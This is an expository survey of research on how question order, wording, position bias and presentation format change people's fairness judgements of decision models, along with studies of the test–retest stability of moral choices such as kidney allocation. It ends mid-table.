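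*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) explains such reversals by how easy each feature is to judge alone. On this account, a participant who sees only one settlement has little idea whether $600 is a good result, but can see that the neighbour gets more. When the settlements are side by side, $600 is obviously better than $500.

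The neighbour experiment changed both the question and the presentation, since participants chose in one case and rated in the other. In another experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, all participants were asked the same question, how much salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in a particular language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more ($33,200 against $31,200), but those who saw only one candidate offered the experienced one less ($26,800 against $32,700). Students can judge a grade average by itself, but 70 programs is hard to judge without another number to compare it with.

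Fairness studies probably have the same problem. A false negative rate of 25% is hard to judge on its own, but people can see a gap between two groups without comparing models. Someone who saw only the equal model from Srivastava and colleagues' three-model survey would find no gap to object to. If they also saw the most accurate model, they could see that the equal model made both groups worse off. People may therefore seem to care more about equality, and less about accuracy, when they rate models one at a time than when they compare them. The neighbour experiment only partly supports this prediction, because its participants imagined receiving the money themselves, while most respondents in fairness studies judge decisions about others.

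Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) found evidence of a related effect with models. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* asked people how just they found automated decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance and other matters. The decisions came with explanations in different styles, and the style affected people's judgements mainly when they saw more than one. When people saw the same style repeatedly, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect. Depending on which design they used, a researcher could have concluded that explanation style matters or that it doesn't.

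There may be no presentation that reveals people's real preference. *The Construction of Preference* describes preferences as "often constructed—not merely revealed—in the elicitation process." It is better to choose a presentation based on how someone will use the answer. A bank choosing between two candidate models evaluates them jointly, so paired choices suit it. A loan applicant usually encounters only one model, so a study of how applicants will react should show each person one model.

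A study that shows respondents one model at a time could also give them a point of comparison. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two business-school applicants who score 590 and 610 on an entrance test. An evaluator who knows that the average is 500 will consider both scores good, but one who knows that it is 600 will consider 610 good and 590 bad. Telling respondents the usual range of false negative rates would make a rate of 25% easier to judge, but the range would also influence their judgment.

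### First or second on the screen

Even in a paired choice, one model has to come first. A person who favours whichever option comes first will sometimes choose it for no other reason. Bradley–Terry can allow for this with one extra number, b, the bonus for being first:

ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = u(A) − u(B) + b, when A is first

ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = u(A) − u(B) − b, when A is second

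If model A's true advantage is 0.4 in log-odds and the model shown first gets a bonus of 0.3, A's log-odds of being chosen are 0.7 when it is first and 0.1 when it is second. People then choose A 66.8% of the time when it is first and 52.5% when it is second. The average is 59.7%, close to the 59.9% that A would get without any bonus.

Averaging percentages works less well when the bonus is large. With a bonus of 2, the two percentages are 91.7% and 16.8%, which average 54.2%. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to correct AI judges, and warns against fitting Bradley–Terry to averaged percentages for this reason. Averaging the log-odds, 2.4 and −1.6, gives the true advantage of 0.4 exactly.

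Researchers can sometimes estimate the bonus without showing any pair in both orders. Suppose A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 0.4, so A leads C by 0.8. If the earlier letter always comes first, the observed log-odds are 0.7, 0.7 and 1.1. Without the bonus, the first two would add up to the third. They exceed it by 0.3, which is the bonus. This calculation assumes, as Bradley–Terry does, that differences add up. If respondents belong to camps with different values, the differences may not add up, and the analyst would mistake disagreement for a position effect. Showing each pair in both orders avoids the problem.

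Studies of AI-written text suggest that position effects in people are often small. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators favoured the later answer by only 5.1%. A bonus of 0.3 would have a larger effect, making people choose the first of two equally good options 57% of the time. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the options swapped, and on average more than 90% of people's verdicts stayed the same. Position may matter more for tables of predictions than for text, since many respondents find tables hard to read and have less information to base a choice on.

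### Balancing a group and balancing a person

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or showing A first to half the respondents and second to the rest. With 1,000 respondents and the numbers above, about 334 of the 500 who see A first choose it, as do about 262 of the 500 who see it second. The total of 596 is close to the 599 expected without a bonus.

However, each individual's answer remains uncorrected, because each respondent saw the models in only one order and answered with the bonus in effect. The two errors cancel only when the researcher combines the answers from both orders. That is enough to find out which model most people prefer, but not to decide which definition of fairness a particular person holds. With two groups, the response model that Srivastava and colleagues used never gives an answer log-odds above 0.5, so an uncorrected bonus of 0.3 would be more than half as large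 as the strongest signal any table could give.

To correct for the effect of order on one person's answer, the researcher has to ask that person the same question in both orders, preferably some time apart, which doubles the number of questions. Someone who chooses model A both times probably prefers it. Someone who chooses whichever model comes first both times probably sees little difference between them.

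Adaptive questioning, such as the EC² method, makes it harder to balance the order in which models appear, because nobody knows in advance which pairs a person will see. With a fixed list of 20 questions, a researcher can put the model favoured by each definition first about half the time. An adaptive program can only toss a coin for each question, and 20 tosses will split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time. If a person picks a model because it came first, that answer also changes which questions come next. Two people with identical values can therefore get different questions, and the researcher may not have answers to the same pair in both orders to average.

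Position bias would especially affect the threshold search of Hiranandani and colleagues if the program always showed the lower threshold first. Each comparison would then bias the estimate in the same direction, with the most effect in the later rounds, when the models are nearly the same. Randomising the positions would prevent this drift. Including b in the response model would help more, because it would let the program treat the choice of a first-placed model as slightly weaker evidence.

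### When earlier questions change later answers

Swapping the positions of two models on the screen doesn't remove the effects of earlier questions. The best evidence on how earlier questions affect moral judgements comes from trolley problems, in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by causing one person's death. In the version called Switch, a person diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills someone, and in Push, a person shoves someone in front of it.

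Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave such cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found order effects of similar size in all three groups. Schwitzgebel (2015) reports that 73% of the philosophers rated the two kinds of case as morally equivalent when a Push-type case came first, compared with 54% when Switch came first.

The order also seemed to affect the principles that philosophers endorsed afterwards. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the researchers arranged a second pair of cases to push opinion the same way,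 the gap widened to 70% against 28%, even though all the philosophers had seen the same cases by then.

A larger experiment supported the effect on judgements but not the effect on principles. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Across both groups, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. In a version where a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor, the figures were 46% and 70%. At least a fifth of respondents would have answered differently about whether the cases were equivalent if they had seen them in the other order. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine at similar rates in both orders this time, at 59% and 62%.

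Half the participants were told to reflect and had to wait 15 seconds before each answer, but this did not reduce the order effect. Familiarity with the cases, self-reported expertise and a self-reported stable opinion did not reduce it either. Recruiting experts or asking people to think carefully may therefore not prevent order effects.

Order mainly affected the ratings of Switch. On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, its average rating rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, while Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. This fits *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), which argues that order affects judgements only of actions people normally accept, and only when those actions come immediately after one people reject. If fairness judgements work the same way, a model with a mild disparity would look worse straight after one with a glaring disparity, while the model with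 the glaring disparity would look much the same in either position.

People can learn from earlier questions, so an effect of those questions on later answers isn't always a mistake. In his reply to critics, Schwitzgebel concedes that most studies with novices do not rule this out, but he doubts that philosophers learned enough from two familiar cases to justify changing their minds. Respondents in a fairness study are usually novices and may well learn. Someone who first notices false negatives in the fifth table may judge the remaining tables by a better-informed standard, and the average of all their answers would then reflect neither their earlier view nor their later one.

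Few experiments vary the order of questions about a model's fairness. The result from Binns and colleagues comes close, but it concerns the number of explanation styles people saw and does not isolate order. The trolley results show that order effects can be large when people judge moral cases in succession, but we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect for tables of loan decisions.

The risk is greatest for studies that classify individuals. A respondent who calls the first model discriminatory because it flags more Black women may apply the same test to every later table to be consistent. After 20 questions, this person will seem to firmly believe in demographic parity, even if a different first table would have led them to a different rule. Having to explain each choice in writing, as participants did in Srivastava and colleagues' main experiment, might strengthen their commitment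 to the first rule.

Only each person's first answer is free of influence from earlier questions, and comparing first answers requires many people because each contributes just one. With a fixed list, researchers can instead rotate the questions so that each appears equally often in every position. Twenty questions need only 20 different orders. Researchers can't do this in an adaptive study, where each answer helps determine the next question. But they can ask everyone the same few questions in random order before the adaptive part begins, then check whether the question that came first predicts the definition of fairness each person ends up with.

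## How do wording and the information shown change the answer?

The wording of a question can reverse the majority view of what is fair. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver and described a company that was making a small profit in a recession, with many people eager to work there. One group heard that there was no inflation and that the company "decides to decrease wages and salaries 7% this year". Another group heard that inflation was 12% and that the company "decides to increase salaries only 5% this year". In the first group, 62% considered the decision unfair, compared with 22% in the second.

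A 5% raise with 12% inflation leaves pay worth 1.05/1.12, or about 94%, of what it was. Real pay therefore falls by 6% in one version and by 7% in the other. Kahneman and colleagues think that people compare the new wage with the old one in dollars, so that they see a loss in the first case and a gain in the second. They found large differences in other pairs of questions too:

| Decision | Unfair | Similar decision | Unfair |
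|---|---|---|---|
| Cut wages by 10% | 61% | Stop paying a 10% annual bonus | 20% |
| Sell a scarce car at $200 above list price | 71% | Stop selling it at $200 below list price | 42% |
| Cut an employee's wage from $9 to $7 an hour | 83% | Pay that employee's replacement $7 | 27% |

A framing effect is a change in answers when only the wording or presentation changes. The replacement's wage is not an example, because the facts differ. The current employee loses $2 from a $9 wage that the replacement never had, and people may reasonably think this matters.

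The other pairs are harder to classify. Kahneman and colleagues treat them as framing effects, but the inflation questions are not quite equivalent for someone with debts. Take a worker who earns $2,000 a month and pays $500 towards a mortgage. After a 7% cut, $1,360 is left for everything else. After a 5% raise, $1,600 is left, which buys what $1,429 bought before prices rose. With the money left after the mortgage, the worker can buy 9% less in the first case and 5% less in the second. Similarly, many people expect a bonus to depend on how the business is doing, so stopping it would seem less like breaking a promise. Reasons like these could explain some of a 40-point difference, but probably not all of it.

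Researchers can show people both versions of a question and ask whether the two deserve the same answer. A respondent who says yes, after giving different answers earlier, was influenced by something they consider irrelevant. Kahneman and colleagues never asked the same person both questions of a pair. This prevented one answer from affecting the other, but nobody knows how many respondents would have defended the difference.

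Questions about models allow a cleaner test of wording, because two sentences can describe exactly the same decisions. For example, "the lender approves 90% of group X and 70% of group Y" means the same as "the lender refuses 10% of group X and 30% of group Y". The second may sound worse because 30 is three times 10, but nothing about the lender has changed that could justify a different answer.

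### An acceptable share, or one worth keeping?

In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) varied both the question and the information. They recruited 150 Mechanical Turk workers and assigned 30 to each of five versions of the survey. In ten scenarios, each participant played one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. Every pirate valued the pieces differently, and participants saw what each piece was worth to their own pirate. Some versions asked participants whether they found their share acceptable. Others offered a swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted a refusal as a judgement that the share was fair.

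| Other pirates' shares | Other pirates' valuations | Question | Counted as fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Hidden | Acceptable? | 69% |
| Shown | Hidden | Acceptable? | 81% |
| Shown | Hidden | Keep or swap? | 34% |
| Shown | Shown | Acceptable? | 65% |
| Shown | Shown | Keep or swap? | 28% |

(The percentages follow from the accuracy that the paper reports for always guessing the most common answer.)

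Changing the question made the largest difference. Replacing "acceptable" with the offer of a swap lowered the rate by 47 points when the valuations were hidden and by 37 points when they were visible. The paper's significance tests treat each person's ten answers as answers from ten people, which overstates the evidence. But both drops would still be significant if each person's ten answers carried no more information than one.

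People can find their share acceptable and still want a better one, so these answers do not show that they were confused. For example, a participant who values the whole treasure at 100 and the four shares at 30, 35, 20 and 15 can find the share worth 30 acceptable and still want the one worth 35. When participants saw only their own valuations, they could gain from a swap in 224 of 300 scenarios, and they took such a swap 85% of the time. The swap question measures whether people can do better as much as whether they feel unfairly treated. Hosseini and colleagues leave open whether the two questions capture different aspects of fairness or whether the question itself changes how people see their share.

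The choice of question also affects which definition of fairness people seem to favor. Economists call a division proportional if each of n people receives at least 1/n of the total value by their own valuation, which is 25 out of 100 for four pirates. They call it envy-free if nobody values another person's share above their own. A pirate with the share of 30 has a proportional share but envies the pirate with 35. Envy-freeness is the stricter requirement when values are additive, because a share at least as good as each of the other three must be worth at least a quarter of the total.

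Participants judged envy-free divisions fair significantly more often than proportional ones when they were offered a swap, whether or not they saw the other pirates' valuations. When they were asked whether the share was acceptable, the difference was not significant in either case. This nearly follows from the definitions. In an envy-free division nobody gains from a swap, so a participant who wants the most valuable share will always keep their own. A participant deciding whether a share is acceptable can just consider whether it is large enough. When Hosseini and colleagues trained decision trees to predict the answers, the best predictor of "acceptable" was the fraction of the treasure a person received, and the best predictor of a swap was how much that person could gain from one.

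Each version of the survey had only 60 answers for each kind of division, too few to reliably detect a difference of ten points. The lack of a difference under the "acceptable" question therefore does not prove that people regard the two definitions as equally fair.

The effects of information are less certain than the effect of the question. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that showing the other pirates' shares made people's own shares seem fairer, because the rate at which people judged them fair rose from 69% to 81%. However, the version that hid those shares used a different mix of divisions. It replaced the envy-free and nearly envy-free divisions in the other versions with some deliberately small shares, which participants mostly rejected, and some very large ones. The differences were not significant for the three kinds of division that both versions used.

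With the "acceptable" question, the rate was 81% when the other pirates' valuations were hidden and 65% when they were shown. With the swap question, the rate was 34% when they were hidden and 28% when they were shown, which is not a significant difference. Even the 16-point difference would not be significant if each person's answers counted only once. The versions that showed valuations also had a different tutorial, which made participants work out how another pirate valued the shares, and participants found these versions harder. The lower rates could therefore come from the valuations, the tutorial or the extra effort.

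A person applying either definition to their own share needs only their own valuations, so seeing other people's is not a good reason to change their answer. It may be a good reason for someone who wants everybody to be satisfied. One participant found their own share acceptable but added that "it doesn't necessarily mean that it was fair for the whole crew!"

A lender could face the same ambiguity. Applicants may broadly agree that a model is acceptable, while most of them would rather have a different model judge them. Both results would be correct because accepting a model is different from preferring it.

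### The same gap with and without an explanation

The cancer-prediction study by Tong and colleagues kept the question the same and changed what people knew about the cause of a disparity. Each of its 28 questions described models that learned from only one race, then asked participants to rate three models for use with both. In the paper's example, the model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and the one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. The three models to rate were:

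| Model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Gap preserved | 88% | 78% |

Tong and colleagues combined seven descriptions of the single-race models with four of the training data. Some questions left out the accuracy of the single-race models, some said that it was the same for both races, and the rest said that it was ten points higher for one race or the other. The amount of training data was unspecified, equal for both races, or three or 20 times as large for Race A.

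When the single-race models were equally accurate, participants rated both equal models fairer than the one with a gap. When they knew nothing about the single-race models, they rated the model that was equal at the higher level significantly fairer than the other two. But when they knew of a ten-point difference between the single-race models, they gave the highest average rating to the model that preserved it. The size of its lead is hard to state because the paper only charts the averages on the seven-point scale. The lead was significant over the model that was equal at the average, but weaker over the model that was equal at the higher level, with a p-value below 0.1 rather than the usual 0.05 in three of the four conditions.

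The comparison with the higher equal model is still surprising, because that model is just as accurate for Race A and ten points more accurate for Race B. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the accuracy of the single-race models as a reference point and judged the new models by how far they departed from it. Kahneman and colleagues describe a similar effect with wages and prices, where an earlier transaction sets the standard because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just. Or participants may have doubted the figures. They had just read that a model for Race B reaches 78%, and may have wondered how the hospital obtained 88%. Asking participants which model the hospital should use would help to separate these explanations, since a person who believes the figures has little reason to choose 78% over 88% for Race B.

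The difference between the single-race models is new information, so it can be reasonable for participants to change their answers. If cancer is harder to detect in one group, a gap in accuracy does not necessarily mean that anyone neglected that group. But the gap could also come from poor data, which the developers could fix. The questions about training data tested whether participants noticed this possibility.

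When Race A had more data and higher accuracy, the gap-preserving model had the highest average rating, but its lead was not significant. When Race A had more data but lower accuracy, the lead was significant in three of the four comparisons. A shortage of data for Race B could explain the accuracy gap in the first case but not in the second, so participants seem to have been less willing to accept a disparity when it might come from how the data were collected. The evidence for this is suggestive, because Tong and colleagues do not report a direct test of the difference between the two cases, and they used t-tests for independent groups although the same people rated all three models.

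The participants were also better prepared than most people to reason this way. Someone who does not know that more data usually improves a model could not draw the inference. Tong and colleagues recruited the participants through electrical engineering and computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data-science groups on LinkedIn. Of the 85, 52 rated their knowledge of machine learning at 5 or above on a seven-point scale, and nobody was older than 42. The results exclude another 295 people who began the survey, 186 because they did not finish and the rest because they failed checks of speed, consistency or variety. The variety check removed people who gave nearly the same score throughout, but someone who saw little difference in fairness between the models would also answer that way.

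Practitioners' choices can move in the opposite direction, towards equality, when they first see how a model treats different groups. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023), 88% of machine-learning practitioners chose the standard model for detecting toxic comments after seeing measures of accuracy. After seeing group fairness measures, 42% chose the standard model and 50% chose a model optimised for group fairness. Practitioners need these measures to judge equality between groups, but they can also take them as a hint about what the researcher considers important. A control version could show group measures on which the two models perform equally. If people still moved towards the model with the fairness label or description, the hint would be part of the explanation.

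Answers also depend on what people must give up for fairness. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, when fairness in the prison scenario traded off against accuracy, people favoured "high bias" with no inaccuracy. When it traded off against privacy, meaning a risk that someone could work out whose records had trained the model, they favoured no bias. These answers seem to reflect a coherent view that accuracy in sentencing matters more than privacy. However, words such as "high" and "moderate" leave respondents to imagine how large the bias or risk is. Two people who choose the same option may have very different amounts in mind, and some of the apparent difference between the two trade-offs may come from the amounts people imagined.

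### Text, charts and warnings

People may notice different things in a chart than in a paragraph presenting the same data. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) recruited 80 Americans online and analysed answers from 75. Each participant judged ten items of information about a person, such as age, loan amount and number of prior convictions. They decided whether an algorithm should use each item to predict reoffending or failure to repay a loan, and rated how fair it would be to include it. Half saw the data as a scatterplot and half as a written summary, and some in each half also saw who had reoffended or defaulted.

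Overall, participants were more likely to include a fact when they read about it in text, but the direction of the effect depended on the fact. In the lending scenario, the fitted model implies that text roughly doubled the odds of including the loan amount but cut the odds of including age by more than half. A researcher's conclusion about whether text makes people more accepting would therefore depend on whether they tested only financial facts or only age.

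van Berkel and colleagues suggest that the scatterplots made differences between groups clearer, so that the facts seemed less fair to use. This fits the result for loan amount but not the one for age. The two presentations were also not fully equivalent, because the text summarised the data in three categories and the scatterplot showed individual records. Participants who saw scatterplots split by outcome were less confident in their decisions, and one called the graphs "incredibly difficult for me to decipher". Some of the effect may therefore come from lost detail in one version and misreading in the other, not from the format alone.

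In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) had participants compare whole models by choosing which of two automated investors to trust with money. One paid men and women the same return, and the other paid one gender more but had a higher average return. In the first experiment, 1,326 people made 48 choices each. They chose the equal model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns as text and 34.8% when they saw bar charts. Gaba and colleagues suggest that numbers make it easy to subtract one return from another, while charts draw attention to the tallest bar.

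Their second experiment compared eight wordings with four styles of chart, and the advantage of text disappeared. Participants chose the equal model 41.0% of the time with text and 42.7% with charts. Gaba and colleagues report this small reversal as highly significant, but their test used thousands of percentages resampled from only 410 people, so its p-value is weak evidence that the difference would recur with new participants. They also argue that the two experiments are not comparable because the first covered many sizes of disparity and the second only two. If they are right, the effect of a chart depends on the disparity it displays, and researchers cannot correct for it with a single number.

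Answers also depended on who would receive the money. When the unequal model favoured their own gender, participants chose the equal one 22% of the time for themselves and 38% of the time for a client of unknown gender. When it favoured the other gender, they chose the equal one 59% of the time for themselves and 50% for the client. This is reasonable when the question is where to invest, but it would be worrying if the question were which model is fairer, because the disparity is the same size whoever benefits.

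The third experiment added one sentence to the charts, "This robot is unfair to a specific gender." Without this warning, participants chose the equal model 38.0% of the time. They chose it 54.2% of the time when the warning appeared above the unequal model, and 25.4% when it appeared above the equal model, even though the equal model's chart showed identical returns for men and women. Some participants may have assumed that the warning rested on evidence the chart left out, and others may not have checked it against the chart. The warning changed participants' choices more than switching between text and charts did in the first experiment.

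### "More discriminatory" or "better"?

The two studies that showed people tables of ten individuals also worded their questions differently. Srivastava and colleagues asked which model was "more discriminatory", and most people's choices matched demographic parity. Yokota and Nakao asked which was "better", and most people showed no marked preference for any fairness metric.

It is tempting to credit the wording. "Discriminatory" tells people to look for differences between groups, and it implies that at least one of the models has something wrong with it. "Better" invites them to count mistakes. But the studies differed in many other ways:

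| Feature | Srivastava and colleagues | Yokota and Nakao |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Equal within every pair | Unequal in about half of the questions |
| Setting | Crime, skin cancer | Hiring |
| Participants | Mechanical Turk workers | Mechanical Turk workers, 95% of whom reported developing a machine-learning model |
| Visual emphasis | Colours for race and gender | Yellow for the two applicants whose predictions differed |
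| Analysis | Best match among four fairness definitions | Seven weights, four of them for performance |

The first and last rows alone could produce much of the contrast. Srivastava and colleagues could not have found that a participant cared mainly about accuracy, because accuracy was equal in every pair and was not on the list of possible explanations. Yokota and Nakao's formula tends to give a weight near zero to someone who wants equal rates. A person with the same view of fairness could therefore count as a supporter of demographic parity in one study and as indifferent to it in the other.

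An experiment could isolate the effect of wording by showing everyone the same tables and randomly assigning the question. It would need at least six versions: more discriminatory, less discriminatory, fairer, less fair, better and worse. Both directions are needed because people may attend to different features when they look for the worse model ("more discriminatory") than when they look for the good one ("better"). Half of the tables would pair equally accurate models. In the other half, the model with more equal approval rates would make more mistakes.

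The main result would be the share of people who prefer the model with more equal approval rates, counted directly from their choices without fitting a formula. If the true shares under two wordings were 50% and 60%, a study with about 390 people per wording, each answering once, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers could then run both studies' analyses on the same answers to see how much of the contrast between the studies comes from their formulas.

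The two kinds of table would also help show how the wording affects answers. Suppose "discriminatory" and "better" produced the same preferences when the models were equally accurate, and different ones only when the more equal model made more mistakes. People would then be answering two different questions sensibly, since a model can be less discriminatory and still worse. If the preferences differed even when the models were equally accurate, the word would be changing how much the groups mattered to people, and a researcher who wanted to know which model people consider fairer would have to justify using either word in place of "fair".

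## Would the same person give the same answer again?

A person may answer the same question differently a week later. If 53% of people choose one answer in a single survey, they may firmly hold that view, or everyone may be answering almost at random. To distinguish these cases, researchers run test–retest studies, in which they ask the same people the question again.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) analysed answers from 288 people to six dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person so that five others can live. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", then rated it again about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% moved from one side of the neutral midpoint to the other, and those who did moved 3.6 points on average. But 46% of participants did not cross the midpoint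 on any dilemma.

### The same pairs of patients for two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, point out that these dilemmas ask whether to act at all, whereas most AI-related surveys ask people to choose between two options. They therefore asked participants to choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

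Most of the pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. A participant in Study Two could therefore see the same pair 20 times. To make the repeats hard to spot, Boerstler and colleagues switched which side each patient appeared on and shuffled the order of the facts about them. They analysed only participants who gave at least half of the requested answers, which left 19 of 30 people in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two.

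This pair from Study Two divided people almost evenly:

| Fact | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

It is the second controversial pair in the results:

| Repeated pair in Study Two | Share of all answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
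|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Study One had only one pair that really divided people, and its average stability was 89.7%.

Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. One slip in up to 120 answers was enough to fail this test, but slips alone cannot explain the result. On the easy pairs, people departed from their usual answer about 0.7% of the time. At that rate, roughly 45% of people, or about 23 of the 52, would get through 120 answers without a change. Participants also had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they changed it less than 2% of the time.

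### What a stability of 86% means

Response stability is the share of repeats on which a person gives their usual answer. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 62% over ten presentations and 59% over 20, so these are the baselines for judging stability. Stability on the controversial pairs is roughly two-thirds of the way from the coin-tossing average to 100%.

On the second controversial pair, most people had a clear preference, and the two sides nearly balanced. Average stability was 86%. If the even split had come from everyone wavering, with each person choosing patient A with a probability of 53%, average stability would have been about 59%.

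A stability of 85% may still sound steadier than it is. Suppose a person sees a pair 20 times and chooses A 17 times. If a researcher picks two of those answers at random, the chance that they differ is

2 × 17 × 3 / (20 × 19) = 27%

Many participants always gave the same answer, which lowers the average. Based on the spread of individual scores that Boerstler and colleagues report, two randomly chosen answers from the same person to a controversial pair would differ about 20% of the time. This is the figure to compare with the 8% to 20% of people who reversed a judgement about a dilemma, because that study also compared answers from two occasions.

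Some of the instability may come from changes in layout rather than the passage of time. A person who favours whichever patient is on the left will look unstable when the patients switch sides. The scores also pool repeats from the same session with repeats from different days, so we cannot tell from them whether the passage of time matters more than a new layout. Repeating some pairs in the same layout would help to separate the two effects.

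Dropouts probably bias the scores in the other direction, because people who complete hundreds of similar questions may well be more careful than those who give up.

### Haste, complexity or a close call?

Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that people changed their answers because they rushed. Average stability in Study Two was 93.1% over all the repeated pairs and 92.1% for answers that took at least nine seconds. On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they didn't give their usual answer. For the pair in the table above, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on the rest.

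The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either. The patients in the first easy pair differed on all five facts, as they did in the controversial pairs, but four of the facts favoured the same patient. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger study of kidney choices with eight facts about each patient, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied how many facts favoured each patient. People's answers were more stable when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other than when two favoured each patient and the remaining four were equal, even though the less stable pairs had fewer differences, because those differences were in more conflict.

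The best-supported explanation is that people change their answers on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, scored each patient using weighted facts, and measured the gap between the two patients' scores. On the controversial pairs, people with larger gaps gave more stable answers, with a correlation of 0.43.

Part of this correlation could be circular, because the repeated pairs were among the choices used to fit the weights. If someone kept switching between two patients, the fitted scores for those patients would move closer together. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the weights only to the other pairs, and they still found that answers to close calls were less stable. Their method has a different weakness, because fitted weights shrink when a person answers erratically, which makes every pair look close. Boerstler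 and colleagues had removed that effect by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. The finding is more convincing because each study's method avoids the other's weakness.

People's ratings of how strongly they prefer an answer fit this explanation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of all comparisons (51 of 75), but in only 59% (17 of 29) of those where they had first rated one answer "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences.

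Discarding close calls makes the data cleaner but removes the most informative questions, because, as Boerstler and colleagues note, a person's answers to difficult pairs reveal the most about where that person draws the line. The threshold search of Hiranandani and colleagues depends on such questions, since it asks people to compare models that are closer and closer together. This is less of a problem for Srivastava and colleagues' method, at least for people with a settled view. It selects tables on which the fairness definitions disagree, and someone committed to one definition should find those easy to judge, though someone torn between two would find them hard.

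A person who changes their answer in a close case may also be indifferent between the two patients. Indifference is a consistent view, but participants had to choose one patient, so anyone who held it would seem to waver. An option to say that the patients have equal claims would distinguish indifferent people from undecided ones. But the kidney still has to go to someone, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients themselves are not indifferent.

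### Does each person use the same rule every day?

Six repeated pairs are a small sample of a person's views, so Boerstler and colleagues also used the other answers. They trained one model for each session of each participant to predict choices from the facts about the patients. They then had the models predict the choice in all 5.76 million possible pairs in Study Two and counted how often models from two of the same person's sessions agreed. To compare different people, they trained one model per person on all of that person's sessions.

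They needed to know how well this would work for someone perfectly consistent. They therefore answered the same questions with a fixed rule: choose the patient who has waited longer, settle ties by the number of dependents, then by years of life gained, and so on. The average agreement in Study Two was:

| Models compared | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 73.4% | 77.7% |
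| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88.6% | 89.3% |

(A random forest combines many decision trees, while logistic regression gives each fact a fixed weight.)

Even the fixed rule does not reach 100%, because one session gives too few answers to learn it exactly. With random forests, inconsistency therefore needs to explain at most about nine of the 20 points by which participants fell short of perfect agreement. It may explain less, because the fixed rule is easy to learn, with waiting time alone deciding about three-quarters of random pairs. Even a perfectly consistent person who weighed all five facts evenly would be harder to predict from 60 answers.

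Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agreed with themselves only six points more than with each other. This difference probably understates how much more people agree with themselves, because the models of the same person were trained on one session each, while the models of different people were trained on as many as ten. Training on fewer answers adds errors that lower agreement. Training every model on a single session would make the comparison fair.

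They also conclude that participants changed their way of deciding from session to session, but someone whose weights never changed would also produce models that disagreed if they answered unpredictably on close calls. A better baseline would be simulated participants with fixed weights and as much randomness as the real ones. If the simulated participants' models also agreed about 80% of the time, the results would not be evidence that anyone's way of deciding had changed.

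### A change of mind or noise?

Keswani and colleagues studied how people's answers change by showing them the same six pairs twice in each of five sessions. They analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, these participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Over six to ten presentations of a pair, someone answering by coin toss would give their usual answer 62% to 66% of the time on average, so the 80% stability of the least stable pair is less than halfway from coin tossing to perfect stability.

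They sorted participants into four groups by the stability of their answers to the repeated pairs and the stability of the models fitted to each session:

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the most important fact |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but used more facts at the start |
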